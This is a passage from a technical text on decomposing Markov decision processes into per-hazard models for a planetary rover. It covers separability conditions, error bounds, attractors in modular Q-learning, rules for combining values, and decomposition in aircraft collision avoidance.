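The weights $x_j$ may be negative, which the quantum definition does not allow. Chen and Peng show why this matters with an example that amounts to two coins. At each step the coins land on the same side, unless both showed tails on the previous step, in which case they land on opposite sides. Each coin on its own is always fair, whatever the other one showed, and the pair is separable, but no mixture with positive weights reproduces it.

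The coin example suggests a simpler statement of the condition, which follows from Chen and Peng's description of the separable matrices. Two agents are separable exactly when each agent's next state and action depend, on average, only on its own present state and action. Correlation between their moves does not affect separability, because expected values add even for correlated quantities. This matches the graph test, which required that no arrows enter a group from outside.

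Chen and Peng prove two theorems about this condition. The first is that separability is enough to make the sum exact. Suppose only A earns a reward. Multiplying that reward by $P$ gives its expected value one step ahead. Each time we multiply by $P$, B's matrix acts on a quantity that does not depend on B and leaves it unchanged, because the probabilities in each row of the matrix add to one. B therefore has no effect at any step, and only A's own model remains. The same argument works for B's reward, and the two results add.

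The second theorem is that separability is necessary if the sum has to hold for every possible reward and $\gamma$ is above zero. If the agents are entangled, then (swapping the names if need be) some reward for B alone gives a joint Q-value that varies with A's state in a way that B's term cannot match. A's term would have to supply this variation, although A's own reward is zero. Reversing the sign of B's reward reverses the variation but leaves A's term unchanged, because A's reward is still zero, so A's term cannot fit both cases. The harder part of the proof is to show that entanglement in one step never cancels out in the discounted total over all steps.

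The theorem concerns whether the sum is exact for every possible reward, but a mission's rewards are fixed, and an entangled system can still have an exact sum for some rewards. For instance, the sum is exact for any system if all rewards are zero. The theorem also requires each agent's term to use only that agent's reward. In the dust example, the expected wear depends only on the dust level, so a dust term that included the wheel penalty would be exact. A failed check therefore means that the planner can't rely on the sum, though it may still be exact.

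### One action for all the hazards

Chen and Peng's agents each have their own action, so if the physics is independent, each agent can respond to its own state without affecting the others, and the agents remain separable. The rover has a single action shared by all four hazards. The sum is still exact while the rover ignores its hazards. For example, if it flips a coin at each step to decide whether to drive, the wheels and the battery only share the coin, just as the two drivers do. But when the rover responds to dust, that response also affects the wheels, the battery and the radio. A hazard planner is worth having for policies that respond to hazards, and in general those policies fail the exact test.

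The shared cell must also be checked. Chen and Peng extend their results to agents that share an outside signal, such as the stream of ride requests, provided the signal changes independently of the agents. Each agent's Q-value then takes the signal as an extra input. The rover's cell and action can serve as this signal as long as the policy depends only on the cell, because together they form a Markov chain that no hazard affects. If the policy also depends on a hazard level, that hazard affects the chain and the sum becomes an approximation.

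Some machines fall between these cases because one decision has several components. A rover might set a heater and point an antenna as well as drive. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces*, classify such problems by which parts of the model separate. If each component controls its own variables and earns its own reward, the Q-function is exactly a sum with one term per component. If the components have separate effects but the dynamics and rewards mix, their planning method guarantees only a locally optimal policy, unless the Q-function meets a further condition. A heater would give the battery its own control, though driving would still affect every hazard. Each term in their decomposition also takes the whole state as input, so the split reduces the number of action combinations but not the number of states.

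### How large the error can be

When the agents are entangled, Chen and Peng measure by how much. Their measure $E$ is the distance from $P$ to the nearest separable matrix, in total variation. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. So if $E$ is 0.01, some separable model predicts every next-step event to within one percentage point, from every state. If the two agents' rewards never exceed $r_A$ and $r_B$ in size, the sum of the separate Q-values differs from the joint Q-value by at most

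$$\frac{4\gamma E\,(r_A + r_B)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is there because a wrong prediction can affect all later rewards, and the other because a wrong prediction can happen at every step.

With $\gamma = 0.95$, $E = 0.01$ and both reward bounds equal to 1, the bound is 30.4. No Q-value in this problem can exceed 40 in size, so guessing zero everywhere gives an error of at most 40. Accuracy to within one percentage point per step therefore guarantees only a little better than that guess. The ratio of the bound to the largest possible value is $4\gamma E/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.95$ the bound improves on guessing zero only if $E$ is below about 0.013. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold is about 0.0025, and an $E$ of 0.01 gives a bound of 792 on values that cannot exceed 200.

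A refined version of the bound gives each agent its own measure, $E_A$ or $E_B$, of how much the rest of the system affects its next step. This version also applies to the rover, because the proof treats one reward at a time and does not require the agents to have separate actions. In the dust example, a driving rover stops at the next step with probability 0.2 at dust level 5 and 0 at lower levels. The best single prediction is 0.1, so the wheel model's $E$ is 0.1. This gives a bound of 152 on the model's error, but the actual error was below 1.5.

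The formula does not always overestimate the error by so much. Suppose a strong radio link is worth +1 per step and a weak one −1, and that clear and dusty seasons each last many thousands of steps. In a clear season, a weak link recovers with probability 0.02 per step and a strong link never fails. In a dusty season, a strong link fails with probability 0.02 per step and a weak link never recovers. The best prediction that ignores the season is off by 0.01, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ the bound on the link model's error is 15.2.

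In long-run data from this system, the link is nearly always strong in clear seasons and weak in dusty ones, and it hardly ever changes. A link model fitted to such data therefore treats a weak link as permanent and gives it a value of about −20. The true value of a weak link just after the weather clears is about −9, because the link will soon recover. The error is 11, not far below the bound. This case differs from the dust example because the ignored variable pushes the link in the same direction for thousands of steps, and the link keeps the effect of each push.

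### Averages and rare states

The bounds so far cover the worst state. Chen and Peng also prove a version that weights each state and action by how often the policy visits it, both in $E$ and in the error. In the dust example, predicting that the rover will never stop while it is driving is wrong only at level 5, by 0.2 on 10 per cent of steps, so the average $E$ is 0.02. The bound on the average error is then 30.4, which is a fifth of the worst-case bound but still more than the largest possible value of 20. The actual average error is about 0.4. Averaging also reduces the error bound from overlapping rewards. If the frozen battery and the dead link coincide on 1 per cent of steps, and that is the rarest of the four combinations, this bound falls from 50 to 2.

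For hazards, though, averages can hide errors in important cases. In the radio example, nearly all the error falls on links that do not match the season. The rover rarely sees these links, so the average error and the average $E$ are both close to zero. Dangerous combinations of hazards are often rare too. Koller and Parr (2000), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, raise the related objection that approximations weighted by how often the current policy visits each state are badly suited to improving that policy. An improved policy may lead to states that the old one seldom reached, where the old weights allowed large errors.

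The averaged bound works best with many similar agents. Chen and Peng apply it to restless bandits, where a planner can activate only $M$ of $N$ identical agents at each step, as when a health service can contact only some of its patients each day. An index policy ranks the agents by their individual states and activates the highest-ranked ones. Whether a given agent is active depends on how many others rank above it, so the agents are entangled. But when $N$ is large, the share of agents in each state hardly fluctuates, and an agent's own state nearly determines whether it will be active. Under two technical conditions that exclude cyclic or chaotic behaviour, each agent's average $E$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$. The bound on the total error then grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, while the total value typically grows as $N$.

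Chen and Peng's simulations are consistent with this. With up to 1,800 agents of four states each, the error never exceeded 3 per cent of the total value. But the simulations used $\gamma = 0.5$, which makes the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ equal to 8, and at $\gamma = 0.95$ it is 1,520. The rover has a much longer horizon, and its four hazards are too few and too different to average out.

### Estimating the entanglement from data

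A planner can estimate the average $E$ without listing the joint states. The method is to run the policy for $T$ steps and record the full state and action at each one. For every recorded step, the planner computes the probabilities of what comes next for one agent, given the full state. It then looks for the model $P_A$, based on that agent's own state and action alone, that comes closest on average:

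$$E_A \approx \min_{P_A} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),\; P_A(\cdot \mid s_t^A, a_t^A)\big),$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance over the agent's next state and action. The minimisation is convex and splits into a small separate problem for each local state and action. In Chen and Peng's simulation with 900 agents, the estimate settled in fewer than 900 steps. For the rover, the dynamic Bayesian network and the policy supply the one-step probabilities, so the planner can do all this in simulation before building any hazard model.

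If the physics is already separate and only the policy links the agents, the planner can find an upper limit on $E$ without the full calculation by comparing the actual policy with the best imitation of it that uses only one agent's own state. For the wheel model, the best imitation is to always drive, which is wrong on the 5 per cent of steps when dust is at level 6. That gives an upper limit of 0.05, compared with 0.02 from the full calculation.

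A low average $E$ guarantees a low average error, but when the average $E$ is high, the error can be either high or low, as the dust example shows. The estimate holds only for the policy that generated the data, so a planner that uses the sum to find a better policy has to estimate $E$ again for the new one. A simulation in which two hazards never occur together provides no evidence about how they behave together, so it makes sense to start some runs with both hazards present.

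### Leaving out weak influences

Modellers often leave out an arrow on purpose because the influence looks weak. Lu and colleagues call this approximate factorization. Their practical example is a wind farm with a battery, where the state consists of the wind output, the electricity price and the battery's charge. Wind has some effect on the next price, but much less than the current price does, so they drop the arrow from wind to price and model the three variables separately.

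Two kinds of error can result. The approximate model may ignore a variable that matters, and it may treat changes that happen together as independent. Under a fixed policy the second kind does no harm to a sum, as the coins showed. Here it does count, because Lu and colleagues multiply the small models back together and search for the best policy in the product, and the best policy may depend on which combinations are likely. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in their Q-values is at most

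$$\varepsilon + \frac{\gamma \Delta_P}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\Delta_R}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\Delta_P$ is the error in the transition probabilities. Collecting more samples reduces $\varepsilon$ and leaves the other two terms unchanged. They set a floor on what the bound can guarantee, however much data the planner has.

Lu and colleagues define $\Delta_P$ as the largest error in any single transition probability. This is too lenient when there are many possible next states, because a thousand tiny errors can add up to a completely wrong prediction. Defining $\Delta_P$ as the total variation distance avoids this problem, and the formula then holds by a standard argument. With a distance of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the floor is 3.8, while the values themselves are at most 20.

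The floor appears in their experiments. On random problems with four variables of five values each, they compared a full split into four parts, a split into two pairs and no split at all. Models with finer splits learned faster but ended with higher error, and the full split's error levelled off at the highest value. A biased model can still be the better choice when data are scarce. At the wind farm, with 60,000 samples (roughly a year of operation), the factorized model led to penalty costs 19.3 per cent lower than the same method without factorization.

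Chen and Peng's later analysis implies a similar limit for separately learned values. Even with unlimited data, each agent's model converges to an average over the other agents' states, and any error from that averaging remains.

The wind farm gained by needing less data, but its planner still had to compute a value for every joint state. A rover team with a good simulator can easily get more data, and its bottleneck is computation. If dropping the arrow from wheel damage to battery temperature causes an error of 0.01 in total variation, the guaranteed accuracy can never be better than about a fifth of the largest possible value. Merging the two hazards removes that error but raises the total number of states from 14,400 to 39,200. At that size merging is the better choice, and dropping arrows makes sense only where the merged model would be too large to solve.

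## Building and solving one model per hazard

After these checks, the modeller knows which hazards to merge and which influences to leave out, and can turn each group of variables into a small MDP. Most of this work is routine, but choosing the policy each model assumes for the future is difficult. Each model needs such a policy because every Q-value depends on what the rover does after the current step. If each model assumes the policy that is best for its own hazard, an action can rank first in every model and still be a bad choice.

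### Choosing the variables

Boutilier, Brafman and Geib (1997), in *Prioritized Goal Decomposition of Markov Decision Processes*, start each model with the variables in its reward. They add every variable that affects how those can change, then repeat this for the new variables until there are no more to add. In their machine-shop example, one goal is a hole in a part. The drill works only if its bit is cool, so the model must include whether the bit is hot. Drilling tends to heat the bit if the part is in its pressed state, so the model must also include whether the part is pressed. It omits the paint and the second part, which leaves three yes-or-no variables, or eight states.

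For the rover's battery penalty, the procedure adds the battery's temperature and the cell, then stops. If wheel damage heats the battery, the procedure also adds wheel damage. A group built this way has no arrows coming in from outside, so it always passes the graph test.

Boutilier and colleagues also advise putting rewards that depend on each other into the same model. In their shop example, a hole earns 10 only if the part is also pressed, so it makes little sense to plan for the hole alone. A frozen battery and a dead radio link can each lose the rover the same day of work. A model of both battery and radio would have 400 × 10 × 12 = 48,000 states and would count that lost day only once.

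### Assumptions about the omitted hazards

If the model with wheel damage is too large, the modeller has to choose one heating probability for all wheel conditions. The modeller can treat the damage as absent, take an average or assume the worst.

Suppose the rover has three sunny steps to drive, and its battery is three levels below the temperature that causes damage. Damage carries a penalty of 100. Each step raises the temperature by one level with probability 0.2 if the wheels are sound and 0.6 if they are badly worn, and the battery doesn't cool on the way. The wheels are badly worn on 10 per cent of drives. A shaded detour avoids the risk but carries a penalty of 2.

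| Assumed wheel damage | Heating probability per step | Risk of battery damage | Expected cost of driving on | Better choice in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.8 | Drive on |
| Average | 0.24 | 1.4% | 1.4 | Drive on |
| Worst case | 0.6 | 21.6% | 21.6 | Detour |

The best policy is to drive on with sound wheels and take the detour with worn ones, at an average cost of 0.92, but a battery model without a wheel variable can't represent it. The worst-case assumption leads to always taking the detour, which costs 2, while the average assumption leads to always driving on, which costs 2.88 on average. The average assumption does worse here because multiplying 0.24 by itself three times treats the rover as if it drew a new set of wheels at every step, when worn wheels actually stay worn for all three.

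When a planner learns a model from data, the model is an average even if nobody chose to average. Chen and Peng point out that the usual learning method treats each agent's own records as a Markov chain, even though variables the agent can't see affect what happens next.

Worst-case assumptions cause a different problem when there are several models. Each model uses the worst case for the other three hazards at every step, and these worst cases may be incompatible. The sum then includes penalties for combinations that never occur, so the rover may avoid drives that are quite safe.

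### Dividing the reward and storing the results

A site worth 10 should contribute 10 to the sum. If all four models included its full value, it would contribute 40, and the rover would accept expected damage of up to 40 to reach it. Penalties that belong to no particular hazard, such as one for the energy used in a drive, should also be counted only once in the sum. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, splits the reward of a simulated lunar lander into components that add up to the original, with separate ones for the crash penalty, the landing bonus and the fuel for the main and side engines.

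The modeller can split the task reward equally among the models or assign it all to one. This choice doesn't affect the sum if every model evaluates the same policy, but it matters if each model is optimised separately. For example, if a wheel model gets none of the task reward, its best plan is never to drive again.

Solving all four hazard models takes about 0.15 seconds in total for 690 sweeps, compared with 11 minutes for the joint model.

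The planner should keep the Q-value of every action in every state, 72,000 numbers in total. Suppose north's Q-value is 0.1 higher than east's in each of three models, but 20 lower in the radio model. If the planner stored only the best action from each model, a majority vote would send the rover north, gaining 0.3 and losing 20. The stored values also help engineers understand a decision. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare two actions component by component and find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here, the radio link alone justifies going east.

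### The policy each model assumes

With a single MDP, we naturally assume that the rover follows the best policy after its first action. But the four hazard models have four different best policies, and the rover can follow only one.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this problem for modules that learn from experience. Each module has its own reward and learns its own Q-values. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. After each step, a module moves its Q-value for the last action towards a target, and Russell and Zimdars compare two ways of setting it:

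$$\text{local Q-learning: } r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{local Sarsa: } r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a_{\text{next}}).$$

Here $r_i$ is the module's reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that the arbitrator actually takes there. Local Q-learning assumes that the module will control all future actions, whereas local Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action) evaluates the policy that the whole system follows. Russell and Zimdars show that local Sarsa reaches a globally optimal policy and local Q-learning does not, and illustrate this in racing and scheduling, two domains that need well-coordinated behaviour.

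The difference comes from what the modules' targets add up to. The Sarsa targets add up to the total reward plus $\gamma$ times the total Q-value of one action, so the modules together carry out ordinary Sarsa on the whole problem. The Q-learning targets add up to the total reward plus $\gamma$ times a sum of maxima, each of which may belong to a different action. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, use Russell and Zimdars's name for this error, the "illusion of control".

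Russell and Zimdars add that the modules can sometimes use much smaller state and action spaces. But Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the convergence analysis doesn't cover modules that, like a hazard model, train on only part of the state.

### Why the error is optimistic

If the rewards add and each hazard model has the correct dynamics, the sum of the separate optimal values is never below the true optimum. To prove this, let $\pi^*$ be the best joint policy, and let $V_i^{\pi^*}(s)$ be the part of its value that comes from hazard $i$'s reward. Expected values add, so these parts sum to the joint optimum $V^*(s)$. Let $V_i^*(s_i)$ be the optimal value in hazard model $i$, where $s_i$ is the cell and that hazard's level. This is the most that any policy can earn from hazard $i$'s reward, so $\pi^*$ can't earn more. Although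 $\pi^*$ can respond to the other hazards, this gives it no advantage, because their levels reveal nothing more about hazard $i$'s future once its own state and the action are known. Therefore

$$V^*(s) = \sum_i V_i^{\pi^*}(s) \;\le\; \sum_i V_i^*(s_i).$$

The same argument works for Q-values.

Singh and Cohn, in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same bound by starting with a separate action for each hazard. The planner could then follow the best policy for each one, and the values would add exactly. Requiring one shared action removes options, which can lower the total but not raise it.

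The inequality can fail if either assumption is false. Overlapping penalties, like those for the battery and the radio, can make the sum too pessimistic, as can worst-case assumptions about omitted hazards.

An upper bound can still be useful for planning. Singh and Cohn pair it with a lower bound and discard any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. They tested this on a five-by-five grid, where an agent earned 0.5 for each step it avoided a predator and 1 for each piece of food. The separate tasks had 625 states each, and the joint task had 15,625. Starting from the two separate solutions, their method found the joint optimum in a fifth to a quarter of the updates that value iteration needed from scratch. Acting on the separate solutions took no further computation but earned much less than the optimum. Their lower bound, the largest of the separate values, requires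 rewards that are never negative. For hazards with penalties, a planner could instead use the value of any policy the rover can follow as the lower bound.

The error raises the value of some actions more than others, so it can change which action the rover chooses. It tends to be largest for actions that postpone a conflict between hazards, because each model is solved as if the rover will later resolve the conflict in the way that best handles that model's hazard.

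### Wait or retreat

Suppose the rover is on a slope with bad weather coming. It can retreat to flat ground at a cost of 3 or wait at no cost. If it waits, it later has to leave by the left or the right. Going left keeps the radio link but damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. Going right spares the wheels but loses the link, also at a cost of 10. We split the cost of retreating equally between the two hazard models and ignore discounting.

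| Action | Radio model | Wheel model | Sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 | −3 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Waiting leads to no penalty in either model, because the rover can go left afterwards in the radio model and right in the wheel model. The real rover can't do both, so choosing by the sum means waiting, which is 7 worse than retreating. If the later penalties were 1,000 instead of 10, the table's first three columns of values would stay the same, but the loss would be 997. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that a policy based on separately optimal values can be arbitrarily bad, no matter how long the training.

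*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also considers taking the minimum of the values from models solved in isolation, but this doesn't help here because the minimum is 0 for waiting and −1.5 for retreating. Waiting has the higher value in both models, so any rule that respects a unanimous ranking will choose it.

Evaluating one shared policy in both models solves the problem. If the rover will go left after waiting, the value of waiting is 0 in the radio model and −10 in the wheel model. If it will go right, these values swap, and if it will toss a coin, both are −5. The sum is −10 in every case, so the rover retreats. Unlike in the choice between the ridge and the hollow, a sum can represent the optimal values here, and the mistake comes from optimising the models separately.

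### Attractors

If the rover can wait repeatedly, the same error can keep it on the slope forever. Suppose each step of waiting has a reward of −0.2 for lost power, again shared equally, and the rover can leave at any step. Each model's value for waiting is computed as if the rover will leave at the next step by the exit that is best in that model. The summed values are then −0.2 for waiting, −3 for retreating and −10 for either exit. The rover waits, and since the values are the same at the next step, it waits again. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, waiting forever has a value of −0.2/(1 − 0.99) = −20, which is twice as bad as taking either exit and nearly seven times as bad as retreating.

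Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. In terms of the separately optimal Q-values, with any weights included in the rewards, it is a state where

$$\max_a \sum_i Q_i(s_i,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_i \max_a Q_i(s_i,a).$$

The left side is the largest summed value of any single action. The right side is the summed value of standing still for one step without penalty, with each model's value calculated as if the rover then took the best action for that model. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because the actions aren't tied. An attractor can also be a group of states that the rover keeps moving among without finishing anything.

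Attractors can occur without any penalties. In one example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent stands with a wall to the south and a fruit worth 1 two steps away in each of the other three directions. A step towards one fruit moves the agent away from the other two and has a summed value of $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$. Pushing against the wall has a summed value of $3\gamma^2$, which is larger when $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 1.

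The same thing happened in their experiments with Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 fruits, two randomly moving ghosts and about $10^{28}$ states. With separately optimal modules and $\gamma$ of 0.9, the player stayed in the middle of the maze until a ghost came close. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a small grid with gold, treasure and cliffs. Their agent stopped just below the treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode before the agent could get the gold. Pushing against the wall appeared to keep both rewards available, because the gold and treasure components' values were based on different routes afterwards. Two methods that evaluated a shared policy learned the optimal route.

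Lowering $\gamma$ can remove attractors. Each model is solved as if its own policy will be followed at every later step, and a lower $\gamma$ gives those steps less weight. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the separately optimal modules played Pac-Boy almost perfectly. Laroche and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic task, a state can't be an attractor if rewards are never negative, the agent can undo every move, and $\gamma$ is at most $1/(|A|-1)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. For the rover's five actions the limit is 0.25, at which a loss five steps ahead counts for about 0.1 per cent of its size. Even below that limit, the proof doesn't cover the rover, because its penalties are negative rewards.

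Attractors are also impossible if no action is worse for any module than losing a turn, as when a scheduler works on jobs that can only advance. Hazard models rarely meet this condition. For example, driving over sharp gravel is worse for the wheels than standing still.

### Evaluating a shared policy

The simplest shared policy is to act at random. The values of this policy add without the optimistic error, and choosing actions by their sum does at least as well as acting at random. But assuming that future actions are random greatly overstates the danger. On a narrow ridge where two of the five actions lead over the edge, a rover acting at random survives four steps with probability $0.6^4$, or about 13 per cent, although a rover that drives straight may be safe. In Pac-Boy, modules that assumed random future actions seldom collected all the fruit, because they avoided ghosts that were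 still far away.

A fixed policy that depends only on the cell is often a better choice, such as driving back to the lander by the flattest route. If the physics separates, each hazard model can evaluate this policy exactly, and the sum of their Q-values is also exact. Choosing each action by this sum then does at least as well as always following the route, by a standard result on policy improvement. This method needs no joint data, but each Q-value is calculated as if the rover will ignore its hazards from the next step onwards.

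To avoid that assumption, the models have to evaluate the policy that the rover will follow. The policy and the Q-values depend on each other, so the planner has to compute them together. In the version of Q-learning that Juozapaitis and colleagues use, the planner first finds the action $a^+$ with the largest total Q-value in the next state, then moves every component towards $r_i + \gamma Q_i(s',a^+)$. They prove that with a table of all states, and under the usual conditions for Q-learning, this converges to the joint optimum and gives each component its correct share. It also avoids a weakness of Sarsa, whose Q-values include the losses from random exploratory moves if the learner keeps making them, even if the finished system never will.

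A table of all states would again need the joint model's 2.3 million states. A battery model that contains only the cell and the temperature can't determine $a^+$, because the rover's next action also depends on the dust, the wheels and the radio link. It has to estimate how often the rover takes each action at a given cell and temperature. Laroche and colleagues can't guarantee convergence in this case, though their experiments always converged. In Pac-Boy, modules of this kind learned a nearly optimal policy within ten rounds of training. They also performed better with noisy rewards than the separately optimal modules did, even when the noise had 100 times the variance.

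The action frequencies have to come from joint experience, either real driving or a simulation that tracks all four hazards. If the hazards evolve separately, the simulation can draw each hazard's next level from that hazard's own model, without the joint table. It still needs enough samples to cover rare states. A million steps give each of the battery model's 4,000 states an average of 250 visits, but rare states such as an almost frozen battery may get hardly any. The frequencies also change whenever the policy changes.

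Reusing old records can reduce this work. Rietz and colleagues retrain robot-control modules on data from earlier training, without new interaction with the environment. This works because a record of a state, an action and its outcome remains valid under a new policy, and the planner only has to work out which action the new policy would take next. For the rover, every record would need to include all four hazard levels, so separate test logs for the battery, wheels, dust and radio would not be enough.

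## Combining the separate answers into one action

Evaluating a shared policy in each of the four hazard models gives 20 Q-values for the rover's current state, one per model for each of the five actions. The rover can carry out only one action, so the planner needs a rule for combining these values to choose it.

### Five rules on one table

We can compare the rules on made-up values that lead five common ones to five different actions.

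| Action | Battery | Wheels | Dust | Radio | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | −1 | −1 | −1 | −12 | −15 | −12 |
| East | −3 | −2 | −4 | −9 | −18 | −9 |
| South | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −24 | −6 |
| West | 0 | −8 | −7 | −9 | −24 | −9 |
| Stay | −7 | 0 | −8 | −8 | −23 | −8 |

| Rule | Method | Choice | What the modeller must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Add the four values | North | A common cost scale |
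| Largest minimum | Compare the actions by their worst value | South | A common cost scale |
| Strict priority | Take the best battery value, and use the other models only to break ties | West | A ranking of the hazards |
| Veto | Discard any action worth less than −10 in some model, then take the largest sum | East | A threshold for each hazard, and a common scale |
| Most cautious recommendation | Find the best action in each model and take the most cautious of them | Stay | A ranking of the actions by caution |

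If the rewards add and the hazards pass the separability check, the sum is the true Q-value under the shared policy. North is then the best next step, and the other four choices have expected rewards between 3 and 9 lower. A modeller might still prefer another rule because the losses have no common scale, or because one severe loss matters more than its effect on the average.

The sum is sensitive to the scale of each model's penalties. If the radio penalties were four times as large, south would have the largest sum. The sum also counts overlapping losses more than once, as with the frozen battery and the dead radio link. If the models of ten minor hazards each include a penalty of 1 for the same lost hour, the penalties add up to 10 and the rover turns down a drive worth 8.

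Choosing the action with the largest minimum avoids that kind of double counting, but it ignores every hazard except the worst one for each action. An action worth −6 in the radio model and 0 in the other three would only tie with south, even though its sum is 18 higher. A hazard that the rover can do nothing about can also determine the choice. If a dust storm lowered every value in the dust column by 50, dust would set the minimum for every action, and the rover would go north, where the dust value is highest, however bad the radio link was there. The storm would not change which action has the largest sum.

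Strict priority needs no common scale, because it never trades one hazard against another. For the same reason, it can accept a large loss on lower-ranked hazards for a small gain on the top one. Here it picks west, which is only 1 better than north for the battery and 10 worse for the other three hazards combined. Exact ties between Q-values are rare, so the lower-ranked models seldom affect the choice. A tolerance gives them more influence. If battery values within 1 of the best count as ties, the rover uses the wheel model to choose between north and west, and goes north.

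With a veto, the chosen action depends on the thresholds. At −10 the rover goes east, which is not the best action in any single model. At −8.5 only south and stay remain, and the rover stays. At −5 no action remains, so the planner needs a fallback. A veto also applies to each hazard separately and doesn't limit the total, so an action worth −9 in all four models would pass at −10, while north fails.

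Following the most cautious recommendation requires no values, which is convenient when different teams have built the models in different ways. But it treats a slight preference like a strong one. Here the rover stays because staying is 1 better than going north for the wheels, although it is 9 worse for the other hazards combined. The rule also stops the rover more often as the number of hazards grows. If staying is the best action in each model on 10 per cent of steps, independently of the other models, the rover stays on 34 per cent of steps with four models and 88 per cent with 20.

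### When a minimum is exact

There is a narrow class of problems in which taking a minimum gives the exact answer. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the result, which comes from earlier work by Nangue Tasse and co-authors. It concerns tasks that share the same map, actions and dynamics and differ only in the reward for the state where the agent finishes. Each Q-value takes that final state, the goal $g$, as an extra input. The values for achieving both tasks, or at least one, are then

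$$Q_{\text{both}}(s,g,a) = \min\{Q_1(s,g,a),\, Q_2(s,g,a)\}, \qquad Q_{\text{either}}(s,g,a) = \max\{Q_1(s,g,a),\, Q_2(s,g,a)\},$$

and the agent picks the goal and action with the largest result. This works because, once the goal is fixed, the best route to it costs the same in both tasks. The two Q-values differ only in the final reward, and the minimum selects the lower one.

The extra input is essential. Suppose a rover needs a parking site with both sunlight and a radio link. A sunny site without a link and a shaded site with one are both two steps east. A site with both sunlight and a link is four steps north. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and reaching a suitable site adds 10 in each task.

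| Route | Sunlight task | Radio task | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, goal left open | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| East to the sunny site | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| East to the shaded site | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| North to the site with both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the goal is left open, east has the larger minimum because each task's value assumes a different eastern site. The same mistake made the rover wait on the slope, where each model assumed a different exit. Fixing one goal for all tasks removes the mistake, and the rover goes north.

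The guarantee requires deterministic moves, although Leahy and colleagues note that this can be relaxed in practice. A more serious limitation for hazards is that the original method handles only reaching a goal, not avoiding anything on the way. Leahy and colleagues add penalties for crossing undesirable regions, with the penalty for each level of badness $C_p$ times that of the level below. In a deterministic world, $C_p$ is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid a bad region. With a step cost of 0.1 and a $C_p$ of 50, the penalty is 5 for crossing a bad region and 250 for crossing one of the worst regions. Such steep penalties amount to strict priority on a single cost scale. But the proofs by Leahy and colleagues also assume deterministic moves, so they don't cover a rover whose wheels wear at random.

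### Merging plans in order of priority

A planner that follows strict priority and keeps only one best action from the most important model may miss others that are just as good for that model and better for the rest. Boutilier and colleagues designed their machine-shop method to find such actions. They first solve the model for the most important objective. When they merge in a less important one, they use the first model's value function to find alternative actions that lose little or nothing.

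They also work out which aspects of a plan matter for its success. In their example, the first part needs to be pressed, drilled and painted, worth 17 in total, and the second part only needs to be drilled, worth 2. One optimal policy for the first part is to press, drill and then paint. Painting has to come last because pressing and drilling usually ruin the paint, but pressing and drilling can happen in either order.

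The second part benefits from that freedom. If the machine presses the first part before drilling it, the bit overheats with probability 0.9. If it overheats, the second part needs manual drilling, which succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. If the machine drills the first part before pressing it, the bit stays cool and can make both holes. This order is no worse for the first part, but a planner that stored only "press, then drill" would miss it.

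Merging can fail when two objectives conflict, for example over a resource that both would use up. The method then favors the more important objective. It also assumes a known starting state, actions that each have one most likely effect, and rewards that depend only on the final state. Boutilier and colleagues conjecture that the approach extends further, but as it stands it doesn't fit hazards such as wheel wear, which builds up along the way.

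### Avoiding several aircraft

The rules for sums and minimums have been tested on a large scale in aircraft collision avoidance. Large transport aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that uses hand-written rules to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) replaced the hand-written rules with the solution of an MDP for one intruder.

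Each second, the system chooses to issue no alert, tell the pilot to climb or descend, or strengthen or reverse earlier advice. The MDP assigns a cost to a near-collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and smaller costs to alerts and changes of advice. A computer on the ground solves the model in advance and stores the expected cost of every action in every state, so the aircraft only has to estimate its state and look up the costs.

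A second intruder adds at least two variables, its relative altitude and its vertical speed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos estimated that this would multiply computing time and memory by at least 100, which was not feasible for the stored table. They therefore looked up each intruder separately in the one-intruder table and combined the results. This is risky because a manoeuvre that resolves one conflict may create another, as *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011) points out.

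The simplest approach is to follow the advice for the closest intruder. This usually works, since one intruder is normally much closer than the others. But if an aircraft is flying between two intruders that are 400 feet apart in altitude, and the upper one is slightly closer, the system will advise it to descend straight towards the lower one. The system would later reverse its advice, but Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos judged that climbing at once, or even waiting, would be better.

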